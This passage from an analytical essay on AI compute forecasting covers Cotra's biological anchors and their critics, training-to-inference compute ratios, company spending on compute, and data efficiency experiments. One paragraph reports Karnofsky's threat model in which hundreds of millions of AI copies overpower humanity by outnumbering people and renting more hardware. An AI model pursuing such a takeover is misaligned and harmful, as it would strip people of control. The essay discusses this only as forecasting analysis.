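| Medium horizon | Brain-like speed, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
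| Long horizon | Brain-like speed, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 percent. Epoch AI describes the other 10 percent as the chance that all the anchors significantly underestimate the compute required.

Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a default that is probably too high. She gave an 80 percent chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She put the most weight on medium horizons because she thought shortcuts could plausibly shorten a horizon of months to hours or days. These are personal judgements, and she acknowledged that people with other intuitions might choose different weights.

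She also adjusted for what developers had already tried. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP to train, and nobody had produced a transformative system with that much compute. She therefore ruled out anything lower and reduced the probability of values up to 1e27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, while the other anchors hardly changed.

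### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the simplest of the six to calculate. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. That is ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, and less than a hundredth of the 1.2e26 FLOP needed to train the example model with 1 trillion parameters.

Cotra multiplied the figure by about 1,000, a number she described as somewhat arbitrary. Her main reason was that AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also thought babies may be born with some understanding of faces, objects and language, which a model would have to learn.

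Another reason came from Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions typically took 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought training was more like manufacturing.

Even after this increase, she gave the anchor only 5 percent. At 1e16 FLOP/s, 1e27 FLOP covers 1e11 seconds of experience, while the scaling law implies that training needs 6.5e14 samples. The anchor would be right only if a much smaller model were enough or researchers made learning vastly more efficient within a few years. Her objection that companies could already have afforded such a system also counted against the anchor.

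In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes instead assumes that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm unlike those of deep neural networks, that nobody understands it yet, and that somebody eventually will. Byrnes does not fully believe these assumptions, but thinks they are worth following through. If they hold, the amount of data GPT-3 needed is irrelevant, because an algorithm like the brain's should learn from about as much experience as a brain does.

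Byrnes also argues that the factor of 1,000 counts the inefficiency of human technology twice. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a computer chip. At 5e9 FLOP per joule, a figure Byrnes later thought might be too high, a chip performing 1e15 FLOP/s would use 200 kilowatts. The brain uses 20 watts, so the computer in this estimate is already 10,000 times less efficient. Multiplying by another 1,000 would raise its power use to 200 megawatts.

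Byrnes thinks the right factor is well below one, at least after a few years of improving the software, because a program can do what a neural circuit does without simulating its neurons. Byrnes adds that 30 years may be more experience than necessary, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults.

The double-counting argument is a reason to reject a penalty for worse hardware, but not a penalty for worse learning algorithms, which most of Cotra's other reasons concern. Byrnes avoids that second penalty only by assuming that somebody has found the brain's algorithm, while Cotra was estimating what the algorithms of 2020 would require. Both could be right, in which case the lifetime figure would be a reasonable guess at the compute needed for training after the brain's algorithm is found, though nobody knows when that might happen. Byrnes gives more than a 25 percent chance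 that, under these assumptions, training would cost less than $10 million.

Jacob Cannell's model uses neither the horizon length nor the scaling law. It treats the capability of a well-designed learner, animal or machine, as proportional to its total training compute. By his estimates, a honey bee's brain performs 1e17 operations as it learns, a raven's 2e22 and a human's 1e25, while training GPT-3 took 3e23. Cannell thinks this ordering roughly matches how intelligent the systems seem, but he chose the examples himself.

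Cannell objects that Cotra's formula would have put primate-level vision far out of reach in 2022, when image models arguably had it. Whether the formula implies this depends on how much of the brain does the same job as an image model. Carlsmith guessed that recognising images takes 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. With that share, a one-second horizon and Cotra's other numbers, the formula gives about 4e23 to 3e25 FLOP. The model Cannell cites, with vision between a monkey's and a person's, took about 1e21 FLOP to train. On these guesses, the formula overestimates by a factor of 400 or more, although the low end of its range is only slightly above the compute used to train GPT-3.

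Cannell's own model has a different weakness. It multiplies computing speed by training time, so it treats a large learner with little experience as equivalent to a small learner with a lot of it. The example model's training used twelve times Cannell's figure for a human, but this does not show that it can do everything a human can. Cannell accepts that compute only limits what a system can do and that human-level AI may also need new algorithms.

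### Whether evolution counts as training

Cotra estimated evolution's computation by multiplying the time since the first neurons, about 1e16 seconds, by the combined computing power of all the animals alive at any one time. She assumed that a typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 1e4 FLOP/s, and that 1e21 of them were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e41 FLOP in total.

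By this count, AlphaStar's training run used as much compute as about a hundredth of a second of evolution. Since AlphaStar can play StarCraft and the earliest animals with neurons could do very little, modern training must need far less compute than evolution to produce at least some abilities. Cotra also points out that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck often decided which animals survived. However, her total leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment, which could be very large.

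The claim that evolution trained the brain might mean that evolution set the connections between neurons, as a training run sets a network's parameters. Patel's argument from the size of the genome counts against this, and a more precise count strengthens the argument. Each of the genome's 3 billion letters takes only two bits, so the genome fits in 750 megabytes, not 3 gigabytes. That is about one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 1e14 synapses, and *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) concludes that the genome very probably cannot specify each synapse separately.

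Patel thinks evolution found the brain's learning rule and objectives. These could still fit in the genome, and they may have been hard to find despite their small size, just as a password of only a few bytes can take an enormous number of attempts to guess.

Cotra's genome anchor estimates the compute needed for such a search if a developer could do it efficiently. The developer would adjust 7.5e8 parameters instead of 3e14, which reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 30,000, but each piece of feedback would still take years of subjective time. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a system like this. Each parameter would have to control about 13 million FLOP per second, compared with about 30 in her ordinary networks. Also, if the genome's size determined the compute needed, the model that learns video games would have cost less than $3 million to train, and she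 thought somebody would probably have succeeded already.

Byrnes compares the genome to the code of a learning program. Programmers write that code themselves, and they developed today's training procedures without repeating hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. This seems the better comparison. Under it, evolution's computation corresponds to the research that produces a learning algorithm, and a lifetime's computation to the training run that uses it. The more that insight and small experiments can replace blind search, the less of evolution's work a developer would have to repeat. The evolution anchor covers the case in which they replace very little of it.

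### Whether biology is a guide at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, rejects the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that engineers will not build AI the way biology built brains, so the compute they need will depend on what they know at the time and can't be estimated from the number of synapses or the length of a childhood. The essay opens with an invented conversation in 1988, in which he tells Moravec that the date of strong AI sounds very difficult to predict.

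According to Alexander, Yudkowsky reluctantly suggests that a biological anchor for training would belong between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its experience. He expects new methods to move AI from the evolutionary end toward the childhood end, so he thinks Cotra's method is more likely to predict AI too late than too early.

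Cotra's estimates range from 1e24 FLOP for one childhood to 1e41 FLOP for all of evolution. A range that wide hardly narrows down the date, which supports Yudkowsky's point. His objection matters less if the estimates are used only as a rough upper limit. If known methods would work with 1e35 FLOP, better methods can only lower the requirement. But nobody has been able to test whether known methods would work at that scale, and Cotra allowed a 10 percent chance that even evolution's total would not be enough.

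### Later estimates

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute to estimate how large a model would have to be to do anything a brain can do in one second. At 10 FLOP per parameter, the model would need 1e12 to 1e16 parameters. The paper doubles this because efficient training stops before a model has learned all it can. Such models would need between 1e12 and 1e26 training samples. Multiplying the doubled parameter count by the number of samples gives roughly 2e24 to 2e42 FLOP for training. These figures are meant as upper bounds, and they describe human-level AI only if longer thinking is a chain of one-second steps.

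Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, gives a more recent figure. By default, it assumes that training AI to automate every task takes 1e36.5 (about 3e36) effective FLOP, though users can set this anywhere from 1e33 to 1e41. The default is about 60 billion times the 5e25 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for the largest training run at the start of 2025. In the model, AI can automate easier tasks with much less training, so the full requirement applies only to the last and hardest ones.

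Epoch AI took both the range and the default from Cotra's report, so their resemblance to her estimates is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI also cites a median of 1e36 from the forecaster Tom Davidson. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this kind of forecasting lacks, among other things, independent validation of influential models.

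Cotra's figures and *GATE*'s are in different units. Cotra's assume the algorithms of 2020, while an effective FLOP in *GATE* is worth one ordinary FLOP with the algorithms of early 2025. Epoch AI doesn't mention a conversion when it explains the default. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year, whereas Cotra had expected 30 percent. Five years of improvement at 200 percent a year would reduce a requirement of 3e36 FLOP to about 1e34.

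Effective FLOP also differ from the physical operations that chips will perform, because each physical operation counts for more effective ones as algorithms improve. By default, *GATE* limits the total improvement after 2025 to a factor of 10,000, so a requirement of 3e36 effective FLOP could eventually fall to 3e32 physical FLOP. Users who choose the lowest requirement and the largest improvement that the model allows (a factor of 100 million) get 1e25 physical FLOP, ten times Cotra's original figure for a human lifetime.

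## How to compare training with running, and why the answers differ by millions

Dividing a training total by a running rate gives a length of time, which is how long one copy of the system could run on the compute that trained it. For a language model, training takes 6ND FLOP, and a copy that handles r tokens per second uses 2Nr FLOP per second, so:

Running time = 6ND / 2Nr = 3D / r seconds

The number of parameters cancels out because the compute needed for training and the compute needed for running both grow in proportion to it. In practice, the ratio tends to rise with model size because developers usually train larger models on more text. The example model was trained on 20 trillion tokens and produces 50 per second, so its training compute would run one copy for 1.2e12 seconds, or about 38,000 years.

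D/r is the time one copy would take to process the training text at its running speed, about 13,000 years here. The 3 accounts for the extra computation needed to learn from a token instead of only processing it. This factor is constant, so the ratio depends on how much experience the training used and how fast the finished system runs.

### Faster copies and longer reasoning

| Speed of one copy | Running time that equals training |
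|---|---|
| 3.3 tokens per second (speaking pace) | 570,000 years |
| 50 tokens per second | 38,000 years |
| 500 tokens per second | 3,800 years |

A faster copy of the model uses no more compute per token, but it uses up the same compute budget sooner. The number of years a copy can run therefore isn't very informative without knowing how much work it does in a year. For comparisons with people, it's better to count the tokens a model needs to replace an hour of human work.

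Suppose the example model uses 100,000 tokens to do what an engineer does in an hour. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 200 million tokens, and training took as much compute as 300,000 working years. If the model reasons at length, tries several approaches and uses 10 million tokens for the same hour, training took only as much compute as 3,000 working years. The ratio falls because each hour of work takes a hundred times more compute, while the compute used for training stays the same.

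A ratio in FLOP can also differ from a ratio in chip time, because training and running may use different fractions of a chip's peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume ordinary training gets 15 to 35 percent of peak speed. They assume less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because it mostly involves running the model. If serving users is a third as efficient as training, the example model's 38,000 years become about 13,000 in chip time.

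### Twenty, or several hundred million

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes pointed out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. Strangely, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million.

Karnofsky calculates his figure in a footnote to the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 1e30 FLOP to train and 1e14 FLOP/s to run, so the training compute could run one copy for 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He adapted both numbers from Cotra's report, choosing values that fit human-level AI arriving early, around 2036. Cotra's own worked examples give even longer times, 660 million years for short horizons and 650 trillion years for long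 ones.

A large part of the disagreement is about a model that nobody has built. Byrnes thought Karnofsky had extrapolated from current language models, but the example model's ratio is 38,000 years, about 2,000 times the human figure and about 1/8,000 of Karnofsky's 300 million. At speaking pace, the ratio is about 29,000 times the human figure and about 1/550 of Karnofsky's.

The training-to-running ratio in Cotra's short-horizon case is about 17,000 times larger than the example model's. Her case has 33 times as many training samples as the example model has tokens. Each sample lasts 32 seconds, while the example model handles a token in a fiftieth of a second, a further factor of 1,600. Her formula leaves out the factor of 3 for learning, which makes her ratio smaller by that amount. Most of the difference depends on the horizon length, the input she was least sure of. If a human-level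 system can learn mainly from quick feedback, its ratio could stay much closer to those of present models.

That leaves a factor of about 2,000 between a person and a present-day model. Byrnes's explanation was little more than that the two use different algorithms. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain how the brain's algorithm learns from so little experience. If it is true, the ratio depends on the learning method rather than on intelligence in general, so a new method could change it abruptly.

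Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has offered a more specific explanation, which Byrnes summarises. The best use of a brain as large as a human's might be to learn for millions of years, but early humans would have died long before that. On this account, evolution therefore produced a large brain that learns only briefly.

We can check the "millions of years" with the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, the same ratio as the example model. Treating each of the brain's 1e14 synapses as a parameter gives 2e15 tokens, which would take 19 million years at speaking pace. But Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less information than one parameter per synapse would imply. If it stores 100 gigabytes, at one byte per parameter, the time falls to 19,000 years. With Byrnes's original figure of 10 gigabytes,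 it falls to 1,900 years.

Even the lowest of these is far longer than a childhood, so a weaker form of Shulman's explanation still holds with a much smaller memory. Byrnes accepts that there is some truth in it but has two other doubts. First, people's skills seem to level off within a lifetime, which would be surprising if their brains had room for thousands more years of learning, although ageing makes this evidence hard to interpret. Second, the cortex may learn so differently from a language model that the rule doesn't apply to it. The explanation also doesn't show how a brain can become so capable with so little training, which is a question of sample efficiency.

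Some people would close the gap by adding evolution to the human side. Cotra's total for evolution is 1e41 FLOP, which would take one brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s about 3e18 years. That is ten billion times Karnofsky's figure, so a ten-billionth of evolution's computation would be enough. This explanation is hard to test because it could fill a gap of almost any size. Counting evolution also makes the comparison uneven unless decades of AI research count on the AI side.

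Breadth may also explain some of the difference. A training run covers law, medicine and dozens of languages, far more than an engineer learns in twenty years of upbringing. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much of this kind of knowledge as a person does. If training time grew in proportion to what a learner takes in, that alone would reduce a factor of 2,000 to 20. Nobody has shown that training time grows this way, and the guess is about an old model, but it seems right that accounting for breadth would reduce the factor.

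If the human ratio applied to AI, Byrnes's gaming card could train a human-level system as well as run it, and nobody can trace such ordinary hardware. A card that only just kept up with a person would take 20 years to do the training, so finishing in a month would take about 240 cards. Byrnes nonetheless doubted that the ratio matters much for regulation, because even if only a few companies could afford the training, their models' parameters would leak sooner or later, and adapting a leaked model takes much less compute than training a new one.

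### How many copies a developer can run

A large ratio means whoever can train a system can also run a great many copies of it. Suppose a developer trained the example model in about 35 days on 100,000 H100s, then used the same chips to run it.

1. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips perform 4e19 FLOP/s.
2. One copy producing 50 tokens per second needs 1e14 FLOP/s.
3. The chips can therefore run 400,000 copies at once.
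4. If running the model gets only 10 percent of peak speed, the number falls to 100,000.

Dividing 38,000 years by 35 days also gives about 400,000.

The number of workers that a model could replace on the same chips depends on how many tokens it needs to do their work. Each copy runs day and night and produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year. If an hour of an engineer's work takes 100,000 tokens, each copy replaces about eight engineers, and 100,000 copies replace 800,000, the workforce of a large city. If the same hour takes 10 million tokens, 100,000 copies replace only 8,000 engineers, the workforce of a large company.

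Karnofsky's estimate is far larger. Under his assumptions, the compute that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year each, which he compares to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He argues from this that AIs would not need superhuman intelligence to overpower humanity, because they could outnumber their opponents and earn money to rent more hardware. Amodei's estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* falls between these estimates. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matches the clusters projected for about 2027.

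These calculations assume that the developer has about as much hardware as training required. If Byrnes is right about the ratio, that assumption is wrong. A developer with just enough hardware to train such a system in a month could run only about 240 copies, but the big AI companies already have far more hardware than that. Based on Epoch AI's count of its chips, OpenAI could have run about 17 million copies at Byrnes's bound at the end of 2025. Efficient learning would therefore not keep the number of copies small, because the existing stock of chips would set the limit.

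### Why total use might match training

All the copies of a model together use as much compute as its training did once they have processed three times as much text as it was trained on. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* begins with the example of OpenAI, which seemed to come close to that point every year. Its head, Sam Altman, had said that it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

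Epoch AI argues that a company trying to save money should aim to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Developers can often make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for example by training a smaller model for longer. Suppose that ten times more training compute allows ten times less inference compute with equally good results. A company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could then switch to 10 on each, cutting its total from 101 to 20.

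The general rule allows for other rates of exchange. Let T be training compute and I the compute for inference, and suppose that raising T by β orders of magnitude allows a cut in I of α orders of magnitude. A small step of size t changes the total to:

Total = T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

Total compute is lowest when a tiny shift between training and inference leaves it unchanged, which requires βT = αI. The best share for training is therefore α / (α + β). If one order of magnitude of extra training saves two of inference, training should get two thirds. Epoch AI checks this with a budget of 300 units. Starting from an even split, increasing training by a tenth of an order of magnitude and cutting inference by two tenths lowers the total to about 283. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to about 315.

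One side would exceed the other tenfold only if α were more than ten times β, or less than a tenth of it. Epoch AI finds no evidence that the rates differ that much. The argument can still fail if a company has already used every known way to reduce inference compute, or if it misjudges how much people will use a model. The argument also leaves out experiments, which can improve a model just as a longer training run can.

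The same exchange has a further consequence, which Epoch AI calls increasing returns to scale. Twice as much inference compute runs twice as many copies, which produce twice as much. Training compute makes each copy more productive. Together, these give the formula:

Output ∝ I × T^c

Here c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that one order of magnitude of training compute can replace. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a company that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because every copy of the model benefits from the better training, whereas a country that doubled its population would have to educate each additional worker separately.

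This exchange works over a few orders of magnitude at most, and at some point more training would stop improving performance on a given task. Epoch AI also assumes stable prices, although a large increase in AI output could lower the value of each additional unit.

### What companies spend on each

Published accounts report spending rather than FLOP, and few separate final training runs from other research. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, its breakdown of spending at three other companies, and the shares that Denain and Wu calculated for final runs.

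| Company and period | R&D compute | Final runs as a share of R&D | Serving users | R&D for each dollar of serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion | $2.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | not known | $2.7 billion | $1.50 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | 22.6% | $38 million | $3.70 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | 12.3% | $9 million | $20 |

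The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai cover slightly different twelve-month periods. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. These figures probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

In three of the four cases, R&D and serving are within a factor of four of each other, which fits Epoch AI's prediction that neither will be more than ten times the other. Z.ai doesn't fit, perhaps because it had few paying users. But a company's accounts for one year are a poor test of the prediction, because the models in use were mostly developed earlier, when budgets were smaller.

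According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Suppose a company spends as much on serving a model as it did on developing it, but a year later. With fourfold growth, it would spend four times as much on R&D as on serving in any given year. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill went to serving customers, which is therefore compatible with roughly equal spending on development and serving over each model's life.

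The newest totals don't separate training from running. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for the whole year.

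Serving may take a larger share of computing in future. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can supply is growing three- to fourfold. Companies short of chips would have to choose between using them to serve customers and using them for research.

Training and running are becoming harder to separate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, projects that the leading company in 2027 will use 20 percent of its compute to generate synthetic training data and another 5 to 10 percent to run AIs that do research. Both uses consist largely of running models, but their purpose is R&D, so a company could spend most of its money on "research" while its chips run inference much of the time.

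### Errors to look for

A training run of 1e26 FLOP equals 1e11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, of activity in a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s. People sometimes conclude from these figures that the run was a hundred billion times larger than the brain, but the first figure is a total and the second is a rate, so dividing them gives a length of time.

Running a model can take a lot of compute overall even when one copy takes little, so judging the total from a single copy is another error. At Altman's figure of 100 billion tokens a day, serving users for 600 days would take as much compute as training the example model. Only about 23,000 copies working without a break would produce that many tokens.

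Whether companies spend more on training or inference may depend entirely on what "training" includes. In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on serving users as on its final training runs, but only about a third of what it spent on all its R&D. Even a careful comparison of spending may not hold for FLOP. Denain and Wu warn that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar of research may buy fewer operations than a dollar of final training.

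## Whether more compute can replace data when learning from few examples

People become competent after reading and hearing far fewer words than developers use to train a leading model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million between birth and adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold. For the example model, trained on 20 trillion tokens, the difference is 100,000-fold.

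Compute is much easier to increase than data. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining, a model's initial training on general text, grows fourfold. If extra compute could replace missing data, developers might eventually train a model on about as much text as a person gets. If it can't, adding hardware won't be enough for tasks that offer few examples.

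### What counts as data

Patel gives two examples from outside language. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have needed far more driving data. Counting the teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world narrows the difference, but Patel still puts it at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more. People can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to train AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with robots.

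The robot example is useful because the operator and the AI use the same hardware, so the hardware can't be what holds the AI back. But the operator already knows what a cup is and how to pick one up, and needs those few hours only to learn the rest. In the driving example, the network also has to fit on a computer in the car, and small networks generally need more data than large ones.

Words are also only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting sights, sounds and other sensations. If the total were 100 billion, that would be about 260 tokens per waking second, and the example model's training data would be only 200 times larger.

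Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf miss much of this data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a similar argument in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), and adds that sensory input is extremely repetitive. Somebody working at a desk, for example, looks at almost the same scene for hours.

This is good evidence that neither sight nor hearing is essential. It doesn't show that people could do without sensory experience altogether, because blind children still hear and touch things, and deaf children still see and touch them. Patel also thinks that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That seems doubtful for a child whose family signs all day. The right count is probably somewhere between the words alone and the full sensory total. Even at 500 billion tokens, a person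 would have had one-fortieth as much data as the example model.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that the models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language data than children do. Frank suggests that, besides sensory input, children may benefit from concepts they already have and from hearing language in social, interactive settings. Children can also choose what to learn next, which in theory could make learning far more efficient. Gwern doubts that this explains much, since children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

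Another possibility is that most of a model's training text is of little use. Patel's 2023 essay *Will scaling work?* presented a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic argued that if a model reasoned poorly after the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, it was not generalising. The believer answered that most of that input, such as online shopping pages, was irrelevant, and that predicting the next word was almost unrelated to the work people wanted models to do.

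Models still need enormous amounts of data, but they have become much better at reasoning since then, so the sceptic was wrong to treat their need for data as proof that they couldn't improve. The believer had a point about data quality. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which repeated training on filtered text could beat training on the full collection, which was ten times larger. But a factor of ten would account for only a small part of the difference between how much data people and models need.

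Patel's better evidence concerns models that have already been pretrained. For each skill they want a model to have, developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. Some job listings seek specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files. An educated person, by contrast, can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. Evolution can't easily explain this difference, because pretraining should already have made up for whatever evolution gives a newborn.

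Patel concludes that more and better data has driven most recent progress. According to Epoch AI, open models trail the leading closed ones by only about four months. Patel thinks this is because rivals can get training data by querying a public model but can't copy its developer's training techniques that way. The short lag is only weak evidence that data drove the progress, though, because techniques also spread through publications and staff who change employers.

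### How much compute goes into each word

If a brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, its lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP, divided over 200 million words, is 5e15 FLOP per word. Training the example model took 6e12 FLOP per token. On these figures, the brain uses roughly 800 times more compute per word, on 100,000 times fewer words.

This makes human learning look less efficient than the word counts alone suggest, but the brain still uses both less data and less total compute. If it only made up for having less data by using proportionally more compute per word, its lifetime total would equal the compute used to train the example model. The brain's total is actually about 1/120 of that.

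The result depends heavily on the brain estimate.

| Brain estimate | FLOP per word | Relative to the example model's FLOP per token | Lifetime total relative to the example model's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 5e13 | 8 times | 1/12,000 |
| 1e14 FLOP/s | 5e14 | 80 times | 1/1,200 |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 5e15 | 800 times | 1/120 |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 5e17 | 80,000 times | about equal |
| 1e20 FLOP/s | 5e20 | 80 million times | 800 times |

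If the brain runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's spike-count range, a person and the example model use about the same total compute, and the person's extra compute per word could in principle account for the whole difference in data. At Byrnes's upper bound of 1e14 FLOP/s, the brain uses far less compute as well as far less data, so it would have a much better way of learning. Any argument from sample efficiency to a compute requirement therefore depends on which brain estimate is used.

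Two other choices matter less. The lifetime total runs to age 32, while Patel's word count stops at adulthood. Ending both at 18 lowers the 800 to about 470. Most of the brain's activity also has little to do with words, and counting only a tenth of the compute, in line with Byrnes's guess about the cortex, would lower the 800 to 80.

A developer could use 5e15 FLOP on each token in two obvious ways. One is to train a model with about 8e14 parameters, which is within Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses in the brain. The other is to train the trillion-parameter example model on each token about 800 times.

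### Whether larger models need less data

Larger models do learn more from each token. The DeepMind researchers who published the Chinchilla rule also fitted a scaling law for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

Loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. A and B are constants. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Since the formula adds them separately, more parameters can remove only the second term.

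How much data this could save follows in four steps.

1. Start with a model that gets the lowest loss for its training compute, 6ND. At that point, a small shift of compute between parameters and data leaves the loss unchanged, which requires 0.34 times the parameter penalty to equal 0.28 times the data penalty.
2. The parameter penalty is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, of the data penalty. Together they equal 1.82 data penalties.
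3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter penalty disappears. The loss stays the same if the data penalty grows to 1.82 times its original size.
4. The data penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so D can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

| Parameters | Data needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times more | 3.7 times less | 2.7 times more |
| 100 times more | 6 times less | 17 times more |
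| Unlimited | 8.5 times less | unlimited |

Patel rounds the limit to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. An 8.5-fold reduction in data would shrink the 100,000-fold difference in text to about 12,000-fold. A model with 100 times the example model's parameters, or about one per synapse in the human brain by a low estimate, would achieve most of that reduction.

The limit of 8.5 applies only to a model that starts with the best balance of size and data. Developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. By the same formula, a model of unlimited size could match one that is 100 times too small for its data while training on 300 times less data. Some of the most extreme comparisons with people may therefore reflect a deliberate choice to save on running costs.

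The derivation also assumes that the model sees each token once and that the training method stays the same as models grow. It extends a curve fitted to much smaller models, and it treats equal loss as equal ability. The assumptions about repetition and training method are the easiest to test, because researchers can train on a small, fixed amount of text and see how adding compute changes the results.

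### Experiments with a fixed amount of text

A model that trains on the same text too many times starts to overfit, meaning it keeps getting better at predicting the training text but gets worse at predicting other text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as an equal amount of fresh text, but the gains from further passes shrank quickly.

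Kim and colleagues trained their models on 200 million tokens, close to Patel's figure for a person, and put no limit on compute. With standard settings, making more passes over the data eventually made the models worse, and so did adding parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay pulls the parameters toward zero during training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise particular passages. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay.

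With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models kept improving, even at 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little text. The exponent on the number of parameters rose from Chinchilla's 0.34 to 1.02, which means that loss approached its limit faster as models grew. The scaling law therefore depends on the training method. However, the fitted curve still flattened out at a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model.

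Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, worked better than making one model larger. One explanation is that each model learns different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reached a loss for which the standard method would have needed 3.75 times as much data. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised this to 5.17 times. An ensemble takes more compute to run, but Kim and colleagues kept 83 percent of the improvement in a single small model by training it partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight.

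They also reported a much larger gain in mathematics, where they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent across three tests, slightly above the 39.2 percent the usual procedure achieved with 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from correcting poor settings, since smaller batches alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. The model had also already learned from a great deal of other text, so this is more like an educated adult learning a new subject than a child learning everything.

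Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, used even less text and many more passes, training models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Their baseline was eight models trained for 32 passes each and averaged, which matched a standard model trained on about ten times as much text. Their own method saves a copy of the model after every second pass, which gives 128 models from two training runs. The size of the updates rises and falls in cycles so that the copies differ, and most copies also learn from the predictions of the one before. With the same total of 256 passes, this method matched a standard model trained on 12 times as much text. With 960 passes the figure rose to 12.9, or 16 when they measured it by test scores instead of loss.

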